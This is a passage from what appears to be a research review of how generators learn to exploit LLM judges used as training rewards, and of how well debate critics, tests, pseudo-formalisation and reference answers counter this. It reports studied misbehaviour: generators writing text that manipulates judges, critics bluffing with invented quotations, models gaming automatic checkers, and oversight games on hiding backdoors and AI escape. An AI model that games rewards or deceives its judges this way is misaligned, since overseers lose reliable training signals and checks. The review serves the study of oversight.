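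When Ministral-3-8B chose among 16 of its own answers to each of 30 competition mathematics problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the gap was 35 points. This figure is less reliable because about a third of the answers had no final result that the checking program could read. With one answer per problem, and counting only complete, readable answers, the gap was still 14 points.

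### Which errors training finds, and what carries over

A judge may have many weaknesses, and a generator trained against it won't necessarily learn to exploit the worst one first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) argue in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that the generator has to produce an error before the judge can reward it. Which weakness it exploits first therefore depends on how often it produces each kind of error, multiplied by how often the judge accepts that kind.

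Suppose a judge accepts one kind of error 90% of the time, but the generator writes it only once in 1,000 answers. The judge accepts another kind 60% of the time, and the generator writes it ten times in 1,000. The second kind is rewarded about six times per 1,000 answers and the first about once, so training should reinforce the second kind sooner.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 kinds of empty or meaningless response that judges are known to accept. They first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter generator to produce each kind at a chosen rate, because it almost never did so by itself. They then trained it against seven judges. In the 12 main runs where the generator learned to exploit the judge, the first kind to take over always had the highest product, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only six.

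All 12 of those runs used hard problems. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in a group of eight answers to the same problem. An answer scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average if it is the only one the judge accepts, but only about 0.5 above if the judge accepts six. An exploit is therefore reinforced much more strongly when it works on a problem the generator usually fails. This fits Zhou's finding that the danger is greatest where accuracy is low, but the errors here were planted nonsense and the judges had a reference answer. The study doesn't test whether the same rule predicts which kinds of plausible reasoning a generator will learn.

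Some of what a generator learns applies only to its training questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the generator trained on its verdicts 34 points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, so rewarding a particular false fact taught the generator little beyond that fact.

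Lessons about a whole category of question did carry over to new questions. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training on that judge's verdicts, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had declined, so the training had not erased the answers. Lessons about the form of an answer also carried over. In all eight runs where the reward favoured long answers, the generator wrote longer answers to new questions.

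This helps explain how Zhou's generator could fool judges on questions it had never seen. It can reuse a way of presenting a solution on a new problem, even though it can't reuse a specific wrong number. Similarly, in Kenton and colleagues' training experiments, generators trained on a judge's verdicts received almost as much reward on new problems as on their training problems, while the drop was much larger for a generator trained on true labels. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

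### Judges that reason before scoring

The judges so far were mostly small models allowed little reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before scoring give a better reward. They used general requests, such as writing tasks, which have no single correct answer, so a large model, gpt-oss-120b, scored outputs from 0 to 9 in place of a gold label. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate those scores, either directly or after a written chain of reasoning, and then trained three generators on the smaller judges' scores.

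Generators trained with judges that scored directly eventually got close to the maximum score from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using a larger judge only delayed this. Giving the judge a marking guide for each request didn't prevent it, and neither did penalising the generator for moving too far from its original behaviour.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too. Ordinary tests of the judges, which use a fixed set of outputs, would not have predicted this. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the largest direct judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge 85.9, yet the direct judge was a much worse reward.

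The improvement was mostly deception, at least for Llama-3.1-8B, the generator that Liu and colleagues examined most closely. After a slow start, its scores rose steeply, but its outputs showed that it had stopped doing what the user asked and had learned to write text that manipulated the judge into giving a high score. The researchers found this strategy throughout the 100 outputs they read, and several attempts to warn gpt-oss-120b about it in the instructions failed.

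The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the 8-billion-parameter model's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. That score placed the 8-billion-parameter model above much stronger models, including Gemini 2.5. The other two generators did less well on this benchmark, so the training doesn't always produce this result.

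How the judges learned to reason may explain part of this. The successful ones had copied gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Judges that learned to reason by trial and error led to the usual pattern of high scores from the training judge and low scores from gpt-oss-120b. A small judge that copies a large one's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so text that fools the small judge would also fool the large one. Every score in the comparison came from a language model, so the scores can't show how much of the earlier, slower improvement was real.

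### Adding a critic during training

Debate can also supply the reward in training. Kenton and colleagues tested this on AIME-like problems, with a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as the generator and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read the generator's solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate condition, it also read a short critique.

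One model learned both the generator and critic roles. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. If six of the eight votes went to the generator, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The critic therefore gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was right.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). If TP is the number of correct answers accepted, TN wrong answers rejected, FP wrong answers accepted and FN correct answers rejected, then

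MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and −1 for one that is always wrong. The invented judge that accepted 57 of 60 correct answers and 18 of 40 wrong ones has an MCC of (57 × 22 − 18 × 3) / √(75 × 60 × 40 × 25) = 0.57. MCC also depends on how many of the generator's answers are correct. If only 20 of the 100 answers were correct and the judge accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before, its MCC would be 0.40. Kenton and colleagues treated a falling MCC as the sign of judge hacking.

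In the baseline, the generator's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Reward during training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True labels | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the difference between training on the judge alone and training on true labels, though that is only 2.1 points. The stability probably matters more, because a developer without true labels can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop the baseline training at the right moment.

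The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate of the runs they were compared with, which may explain some of the delay in judge hacking. The statistical analysis also treated several answers to the same problem as independent, so its 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak is too high.

#### What the generator and the critic learned

Besides writing plausible mathematics, the baseline generator adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps, declared some problems flawed, and inserted comments that imitated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

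With a critic present, the generator didn't develop the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts. The critic learned to point out missing steps, but also to quibble about the wording of problems. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did so, because its reward favoured objecting.

Limits on the length of critiques were essential. In early experiments without them, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques of more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, but let the critic think privately at any length. They consider judge hacking the default result of debate training without some such restriction, and acknowledge that a short limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. They also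 think the critic has a built-in advantage, since it can tailor its critique to a solution it has already seen.

Some simpler changes didn't help. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, judge hacking came sooner. Comparison can help a judge choose among existing answers, but here it also helped the generator learn more efficiently what earned a favourable verdict. Adding critics that didn't learn alongside the generator worked no better than having no critic. That result may not be general. Kenton and colleagues cite another experiment, which used best-of-N selection instead of training, where critics raised accuracy and optimising them added little.

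They also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words. The critic then bluffed, inventing quotations and claiming the generator had misread the question. Letting the generator reply to the critique made the judge more reliable, and accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critique and no reply.

Even an honest critic would struggle to persuade a judge like this. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on true labels. It learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the truth.

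### A critic that exploited the judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The generator's accuracy also rose in that experiment, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse during training.

A generator's accuracy can rise even as its judge gets worse. Suppose that harsh critiques lead a judge to accept only 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The judge is then wrong about most correct answers, but a correct answer still receives three times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so the generator gains by being right. A judge that accepts nearly everything gives no such incentive.

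The difficulty of the problems may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in Wells and colleagues' experiment could solve most of its problems before training, and that the judge was already accurate. They think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. When most solutions are correct, a critic finds few real errors and can win often only by attacking correct ones. In the Google DeepMind experiment, roughly a third of the solutions were wrong at first, so a critic could earn reward by pointing out real errors.

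The DeepMind result also depended on word limits for the critiques. Without them, the critics exploited the judge too, and with the weakened judge they bluffed even within the limits. Both studies therefore show that critics will exploit a judge if they can.

How much a dishonest critique matters depends on what the developer uses after training. Kenton and colleagues discard the critic and use only the generator's first answer, so a dishonest critique does no harm if the generator still learns to be correct. A developer who also relies on the debate or the judge's verdict after training would need a critic that doesn't mislead the judge.

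## Does the risk grow as generators outpace their judges?

Generators have learned to exploit weaker judges, as in Google DeepMind's baseline runs, and much stronger ones, as when an 8-billion-parameter model learned to deceive GPT-4.1. The risk therefore can't depend only on whether the generator is stronger than the judge.

Someone who expects the risk to grow as models improve could mean any of three things:

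- Stronger generators make errors that are harder to spot.
- Judges do worse as the gap in ability between generator and judge widens.
- The damage depends mainly on the judge's own ability, whichever generator it faces.

If the damage depends on the gap in ability between generator and judge, developers have to improve judges as fast as generators. If it depends only on the judge's own ability, a judge that is good enough for a task should stay good enough when paired with a better generator.

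### Errors that are harder to spot

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 4,444 problems 64 times each. The problems came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. The judges saw no reference answer, but they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

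The researchers used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong answer to each problem from each generator. This kept problem difficulty from skewing the comparison, since a stronger generator makes most of its errors on harder problems. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly every judge showed the same trend in all three subjects. The true-positive rate also rose with the generator's strength, but much less, because it was already high.

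Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of errors generators make. A weak generator often contradicts itself or makes arithmetic errors. A strong one is more likely to make a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. For example, suppose the problem is to find every number whose square is three times the number. A solver might divide both sides of *x*² = 3*x* by *x*, get *x* = 3, and confirm that 9 = 9. The check succeeds, but dividing by *x* has dropped the other answer, 0. A judge that looks for contradictions or bad arithmetic won't find any.

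To test the explanation, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors and missing final answers. It found fewer of these in answers from stronger generators. But GPT-4.1-mini is also a model judge, so if strong generators' errors are harder for models to spot, it may have missed some of the surface errors in their answers.

Faulty answer keys could also exaggerate the trend. When the key is wrong, a strong generator is more likely than a weak one to give the true answer. That answer counts as an error, and a judge that accepts it counts as fooled. Selecting problems that even the best generator "got wrong" makes such cases more common. Still, many keys would have to be wrong to produce a rise of 51 points.

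The trend persisted with two Qwen3 judges reasoning at length, with a much larger judge, and with different judge instructions. Wang's measurements from before training agree with it. He set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of a generator's correct answers. The four judges tested on both of his main generators all accepted more wrong answers from the larger one. The rate rose from 16% to 22% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, and from 27% to 36% for a 3-billion-parameter one. More lenient judging can't explain the increase, because each judge accepted the same share of correct answers from both generators. Harder problems might explain it, since Wang didn't match the wrong answers by problem.

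### Harder to spot, but less common

A stronger generator also makes fewer errors, so fewer may get past the judge even if each one is more likely to pass. Suppose a weak generator is wrong 50% of the time and the judge accepts 30% of its wrong answers. The judge then accepts 15 errors per 100 answers. If a strong generator is wrong 15% of the time and the judge accepts 70% of its wrong answers, the judge accepts 10.5 errors per 100.

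Harder tasks can reverse this. In the invented table below, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers throughout.

| Generator and task | Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted errors per 100 answers | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, ordinary tasks | 50% | 30% | 15 | 25% |
| Strong, ordinary tasks | 15% | 70% | 10.5 | 12% |
| Weak, hard tasks | 85% | 30% | 25.5 | 65% |
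| Strong, hard tasks | 40% | 70% | 28 | 34% |

A developer who replaces the weak generator with the strong one and keeps the same tasks will see fewer accepted errors. But people tend to give better models harder work. If the strong generator is wrong on more than about 21% of those harder tasks, the judge accepts more errors from it than from the weak generator on ordinary tasks. If the strong generator is wrong on 40%, the judge accepts nearly twice as many.

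The last column shows why the strong generator may still be the better choice for hard tasks. The judge accepts slightly more wrong answers from it than from the weak generator, but also far more correct ones, so an accepted answer is more likely to be correct.

Real results fit the first half of the example. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter answers and measured the accuracy of the ones it accepted. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B before filtering and 2.5 points more accurate afterwards. Across all pairs of generators, filtering mostly closed 30–50% of the gap. Filtering helped the weaker generator more, but the stronger generator's accepted answers were usually still more accurate.

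In the self-play study, Chenyu Zhou suggested the same product, the number of accepted errors per 100 answers, as a warning sign before training. It describes only a generator's current answers, and training or selection can make rare accepted errors more common.

In *Variation in Verification*, harder problems didn't consistently change how often judges accepted wrong answers, though the two judges that reasoned at length accepted more. Harder problems did make judges reject more correct answers. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared results, and their own solutions to hard problems were often wrong. In the hard group, 39.1% of GPT-4o's rejections of correct answers involved such a wrong solution.

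In the extreme case, this makes a judge worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks one of the two wrong ones. It rejects every correct answer, and if the generator's wrong answers are evenly split, it accepts half of them. The judge's discrimination is −50 points, and a wrong answer beats a correct one three times in four. Judges did fall below chance on the hardest reasoning questions, many of which had only three or four options. A wrong answer can win this way without being well argued, as long as it matches the judge's own mistake.

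### Does a wider gap make oversight fail?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on the gap in ability. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent:

- In *Mafia*, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them through discussion and voting.
- In *Debate*, a judge chooses between two debaters, who together count as the opponent.
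- In *Backdoor Code*, the opponent hides a flaw in a working program, and the overseer has to say whether there is one.
- In *Wargames*, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from its developer, another plays the monitor, and a third narrates and decides what happens.

Each model got one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

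This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. An opponent rated 400 points higher wins 10 games out of 11. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general rating from ChatbotArena users.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
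| Mafia | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

A judge that picks a side at random wins half its debates, so 51.7% is close to no oversight. These percentages are estimates for the best possible chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed.

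A hypothetical example shows why a chain of overseers can help. Suppose game ratings rise one for one with general ability, overseers have a 400-point advantage over equally able opponents, and the total ability gap is 800 points. A single overseer is then 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. If the gap is split into four steps of 200 points, each overseer is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so all four succeed about 33% of the time.

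The percentages also lie outside the range of the data. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so the largest observable gap was 274 points. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. An oversight success rate of 10% is therefore extrapolated from the fitted lines.

The formula depends on the general gap alone only if the overseer's and opponent's ratings rise at the same rate, so that a 100-point improvement in both leaves the result unchanged. None of the four games meets this condition. In Debate and Wargames, the opponent's line was flat or nearly flat, so a weaker overseer did worse but a stronger opponent hardly mattered. Backdoor Code was closer to the reverse. In Mafia, both abilities mattered, but the overseer's mattered more.

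Backdoor Code also complicates the claim that stronger models' errors are harder to spot. Stronger opponents did better because they more often produced a working backdoor, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those of weaker opponents. This may be because the opponent planted the flaw on purpose, while the wrong answers in *Variation in Verification* were unintentional. The overseer also saw the program with its comments removed, so it had no explanation that could make the flaw convincing.

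Engels and colleagues say the games are simplified. A model that role-plays an escape might not be able to carry one out, and each set of debates used only 20 questions. Debate is the only one of the four games that resembles choosing between a right and a wrong answer.

### Weakening the judge during training

Kenton and colleagues' runs with the weakened judge, which had no private reasoning and little room to reply, are closer to that situation. Without a critic, the generator used mostly the same tricks as before, but it learned to exploit this judge faster than it had the normal one.

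A critique kept the weakened judge's verdicts reliable for longer, and a reply from the generator helped further, although a reply had not helped the normal judge in preliminary tests. With the reply, the weakened judge started from a lower level but deteriorated about as fast as the normal judge did with only a critique. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the speed of deterioration may affect the generator's accuracy more than the starting level does.

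We can't tell from these runs whether the gap or the judge's own ability was responsible. Each comparison started with the same generator, so a weaker judge also meant a wider gap. The gap widens within a run too, as the generator learns mathematics, but by then the generator has had more practice at winning the judge's approval.

### Does the judge's own ability set the damage?

Wang designed an experiment to separate the two. He trained two small generators, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using approval from eight judges as the reward, in 12 generator-judge pairings. Before training, the generators solved 33% and 61% of the held-out arithmetic problems, respectively.

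He measured each judge's quality before training by its *AUC*, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. He then measured how deeply the generator exploited the judge:

depth = (later false-positive rate − starting false-positive rate) / (1 − starting false-positive rate)

For instance, a Llama judge at first accepted 54% of the larger generator's wrong answers and later accepted 91%. That is a rise of 37 percentage points out of a possible 46, so the depth is about 80%.

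Depth tended to be smaller for better judges, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between depth and AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Depth correlated more weakly with the judge's lead over the generator (−0.30), and the interval included zero (−0.80 to 0.34).

Wang also chose two comparisons before running the experiments needed to complete them. In each, one judge had a larger lead over its generator than the other did. If the size of the lead determined how long a judge could resist being fooled, the judge with the larger lead should have lasted at least as long as the other.

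| Pairing | Judge's lead (log-odds) | Judge's AUC | Training steps until depth reached 50% | Later depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B generator, 3B judge | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 82% |
| 1.5B generator, 7B judge | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 41% |
| 0.5B generator, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 98% |
| 1.5B generator, 3B judge | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 65% |

In both comparisons, the risk was higher where the judge had the larger lead over its generator. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead than the 7-billion-parameter judge, but its generator exploited it 3.5 times sooner and about twice as deeply. The judge with the higher AUC was exploited later both times.

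In the full set of results, the depth also depended more on the judge than on the generator. Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 7-billion-parameter one cut the depth by 60 points with the smaller generator and by 55 with the larger one. Changing the generator while keeping the judge moved the depth by 16 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and by no more than 4 for the other three judges tested with both generators. The 16-point change went against the gap account, because the better generator exploited the judge less deeply.

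A judge's quality doesn't depend on size alone. The smaller generator reached a depth of 37% against Qwen, 67% against Llama and 85% against OLMo-2, though all three judges have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

#### How far the result reaches

The main weakness is that Wang hardly tested the situation people worry about most, where the judge is weaker than the generator. Only one judge had fewer parameters than its generator, and it solved almost as many problems as the generator did. Exploitation depth reached 98% against this judge, but it was already 97% against the comparison judge, so a wider gap between generator and judge could hardly have increased it. The smaller judge also came from a different model family. Its AUC was close to that of a Llama judge that resisted exploitation for longer, so AUC doesn't capture everything that makes a judge robust.

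Wang can't formally separate judge quality from the gap, partly because he defines the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the generator's accuracy. Within each generator's results, the gap and the AUC therefore rank the judges identically, and there are only two generators. The interval for the difference between the gap's correlation with depth and the AUC's reaches zero. The definition also compares two different skills, the judge's at ranking answers and the generator's at solving problems.

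AUC also depends on the generator, not just the judge. All four judges that scored both generators' answers had a lower AUC on the larger generator's, so this measure of judge quality already includes part of any effect of generator strength.

The experiment is also small and narrow, with two to four runs per pairing, one set of arithmetic problems, and judges limited to one-word answers. Wang discloses that an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, performed all the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction, and says he checked the results himself. Independent replication would be more useful than usual here.

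Wang cites two other studies that give some support to the same conclusion. Raychev and colleagues varied the size of both the generator and the model supplying its reward in creative writing, and found that the size of the reward-supplying model mattered most. Their paper was not accepted at the conference they submitted it to. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that a generator with 6 billion parameters over-exploited its reward model about as much as one with 1.2 billion, though they noted that other internal findings contradicted this.

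### Which claim has the best support?

The best-supported claim is that stronger generators make errors that are harder to spot. The evidence covers 15 judges and three subjects, with comparisons on the same problems, and Wang's starting measurements are consistent with it. Backdoor Code is the main exception. The claim is about how hard each error is to spot, so it doesn't establish that a user will encounter more accepted errors overall.

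The evidence weakly suggests that the damage depends mainly on the judge's own ability. Long reasoning misled weak judges more often than strong ones in Tu and colleagues' tests, and Wang's better judges held out longer. But the generator very likely matters too, because the false-positive rate rose so much with generator strength when the judge stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues also found that a better judge helped little against the strongest generators. Filtering those generators' answers with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised their accuracy by no more than about 10 points. Wang's two generators may have been too weak and too similar to reveal an effect of generator strength.

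The gap between a generator and its judge is only the difference between their abilities, so it adds no information once an experiment has measured both. The remaining question is whether improving the generator does as much harm as weakening the judge by the same amount.

An experiment could test whether the damage is determined by the ability gap between generator and judge or by the judge's own ability. It would use four generators and four judges from one model family, with the models in each group solving about 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the same problems. Training every generator against every judge gives 16 pairings, six of them with a judge weaker than the generator. If the ability gap determines the damage, the four evenly matched pairings should show about the same amount. If the judge's own ability determines it, each judge should show about the same damage against all four generators,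 and the best judge should stay reliable longest, even against the best generator. The comparison should use depth rather than the judge–truth gap, because weaker generators give the judge more wrong answers to accept.

A version needing fewer resources would extend the DeepMind experiment by pairing the weakened judge with a generator weaker by a similar amount. If the generator exploits the judge only as fast as in the original runs, the gap between generator and judge was responsible for the faster exploitation, but if exploitation is still faster, the cause was the judge's own weakness.

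## What keeps correct answers ahead of convincing wrong ones?

A developer who can't get a better judge can still make the verdict depend less on how an answer is presented. A test does this best, because it gives the same result however well the answer reads. Where no such test exists, the judge can work out its own answer first, consult a reference answer or get help from other models, but a convincing wrong answer is more likely to get past these safeguards than past a test.

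### Tests and formal proofs

Running a program is the simplest check of this kind. The faulty median program returns the wrong result for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, regardless of its comments. Once written, a test takes little effort to run, but it covers only the inputs its writer thought of. Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to pass simple tests without writing correct programs more often.

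A formal proof covers every case. In a language such as Lean, a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones, so calling a claim "well known" doesn't help it pass. But Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) note in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that formalising research mathematics can take experts months or years, and that the available libraries are far from complete. A formal proof also guarantees only the statement someone typed in, which may differ from the original question.

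They propose a compromise called *pseudo-formalisation*:

1. A model rewrites the proof as short modules in ordinary language, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument.
2. The model compares the rewrite with the original and corrects any differences.
3. It checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module cites are correct.
4. It reviews the objections and decides which ones count against the original proof.

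The whole process can run several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

One olympiad solution proved that a set couldn't contain both a number *d* and its negative. A later step assumed that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. A judge can easily miss this change in a long proof, but the module put the original premise next to the step that misused it, and the model caught the error.

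The measured gains from pseudo-formalisation are moderate. On 200 model-written proofs of competition problems, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs with either ordinary judging or pseudo-formalisation, but pseudo-formalisation produced 28% fewer false objections per proof. It also found more of the errors in 100 research papers whose authors had later disclosed a mistake, though both methods missed roughly 40% of them. On 16 refereed proofs of research problems, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the 24 known errors in a single run with pseudo-formalisation and 54% with ordinary judging, a difference of only about three errors.

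Splitting the proof into pieces doesn't explain the gain by itself. When the model checked the original steps one at a time, without the rewrite, it needed about 56 calls per solution to find as many errors as ordinary judging found in one. Without the final review, the method did worse than ordinary judging. Competition solutions averaged about ten modules, so each run needs about ten checking calls as well as the rewriting and reviewing.

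The method can fail if the rewrite repairs a flaw or adds a new one. The model is also told to keep the original wording where possible, so persuasive phrasing may survive within a module. Putting a false claim about the literature in its own module doesn't correct it, so the judge still has to recognise that it is false. For this reason, Barkallah and colleagues let both methods search the web on the research problems.

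### Answers that cheat the checker

An answer can also pass an automatic check without solving the problem. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 open problems where the goal is to find a simple rule that explains a pattern in mathematical data. A program can test a proposed rule on thousands of cases, but it can't easily check whether the rule explains anything.

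One practice problem shows the difficulty. It uses strings with equal numbers of N's and E's, in which the E's never outnumber the N's at any point from the left. For any length, as many strings start with exactly one N and end with exactly two E's as start with exactly two N's and end with exactly one E. The task is to find a rule that pairs them. A genuine solution reverses the string and swaps the letters, which turns NENNEE into NNEENE. A cheating program lists the strings of each kind and pairs the two lists in order. It passes every numerical test, but it works only because the lists are equally long, which is the fact it was supposed to explain.

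Cainelli and colleagues' checker blocks some cheats. It rejects programs that read files and limits their length so that they can't store a table of answers. It also repeats the tests in a different order to catch programs that assign values based on the order of the cases. The pairing trick can pass all these checks. A Lean proof wouldn't expose it either, because the pairing does satisfy the required identities.

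They therefore added a model judge and gave it a list of known cheating strategies. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, correctly classified all 102 test submissions, 51 honest and 51 cheating. This is encouraging, but the problems were relatively simple and Astra had also written the submissions. A judge that missed one cheating submission in 20 would still have about a 7% chance of catching all 51. Nobody had trained a generator to get past this judge, either.

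Cheating was common outside the test. At least 4 of the 21 solutions that OpenAI's internal models proposed relied on it, and in separate runs Astra often tried to game the checker after concluding that a problem was too hard. Cainelli and colleagues still require an expert to review anything that passes both the checker and the judge.

### Making the judge answer first

When a problem has a definite final answer but no available test, the judge can solve it before assessing the generator's answer. Zhou tested this on the wrong answers that self-play had made more convincing. The judge, Qwen3-4B, could see the generator's answer but had to write its own ("My answer: ...") before comparing the two, and it accepted the generator's answer only if they matched. Its false-positive rate was 1.2%. When Zhou instead told it only to recompute the problem and reject if uncertain, the rate was 71.9%.

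The procedure limits false positives for a simple reason. If the generator's answer is wrong, the judge accepts it only after producing the same wrong answer itself. So, on problems where the generator is wrong,

false-positive rate ≤ the judge's own error rate

The rate is usually lower than this limit because the judge's wrong answer can differ from the generator's. The rate equals the judge's error rate multiplied by the share of those errors that match the generator's answer.

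By the same reasoning, the method helps least when the judge can't solve the problem, because the judge accepts a correct answer only if it finds that answer itself. In this invented example, one fifth of the judge's errors match the generator's wrong answer, and the judge is equally accurate on the problems the generator gets right and those it gets wrong.

| Problems the judge solves | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Upper limit on wrong answers accepted | Discrimination, in points |
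|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1% | 5% | 94 |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 40 |
| 15% | 15% | 17% | 85% | −2 |

The weakest judge accepts few wrong answers, but it also rejects most correct ones, so its verdicts don't help separate the two. Rejecting correct answers seriously limits a judge that is weaker than the generator, because it does so on the problems only the generator can solve.

Zhou's programming tests show a similar pattern. With 16 programs to choose from, committing to a sketch of an algorithm first cut the judge–truth gap of an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 points to 23, but raised that of a 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 59 to 64. The limit above doesn't strictly apply here, because a sketch can't be matched exactly against a program. It doesn't apply to essays or proofs either, unless they lead to a single answer that software can compare.

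The limit also assumes that the generator's answer doesn't influence the judge's own. Qwen3-4B got about 7% of these problems wrong when it worked alone, so an independent judge should have accepted at most about 7% of the wrong answers. Under the recompute instruction, Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of them, which shows that seeing the generator's answer had influenced it. A developer can run the same comparison on any judge, or hide the generator's answer until the judge has finished its own. With the answer hidden, Qwen3-4B accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones on the full test set.

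Some of the benefit of solving the problem first may come from letting the judge write more. In Zhou's experiments with Gemma as the generator, the judge that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write only 256. The extra computation is also the main drawback, since the judge has to solve every problem it judges.

Having the judge commit to an answer first also prevented judge hacking when used as a training reward. With the generator's answer hidden, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three training runs. But the generator's accuracy stayed flat, so the reward did not teach it to solve more problems.

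### Giving the judge a reference answer

A reference answer can supply what the judge doesn't know. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured the benefit on 500 pairs using *balanced accuracy*, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct and on wrong answers. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 without help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer. Discrimination rose from 29 points without help to 84 with the reference. Part of this gain is mechanical, because a correct answer in this test repeated the reference. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages, varying whether and where the prompt included a reference.

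Reference answers are less useful when many answers are acceptable. When the judge in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* was given a reference summary, it objected to more of the correct sentences in other summaries, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. A reference answer could also lead a judge to object to correct statements in legal essays.

The judge may also ignore the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with wrong ones. They told 13 judges to mark answers against whatever reference they were given, so an answer that matched the wrong reference should have passed. The table shows how often four judges gave the required verdict on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the wrong reference was a random answer of the same general type.

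| Judge | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
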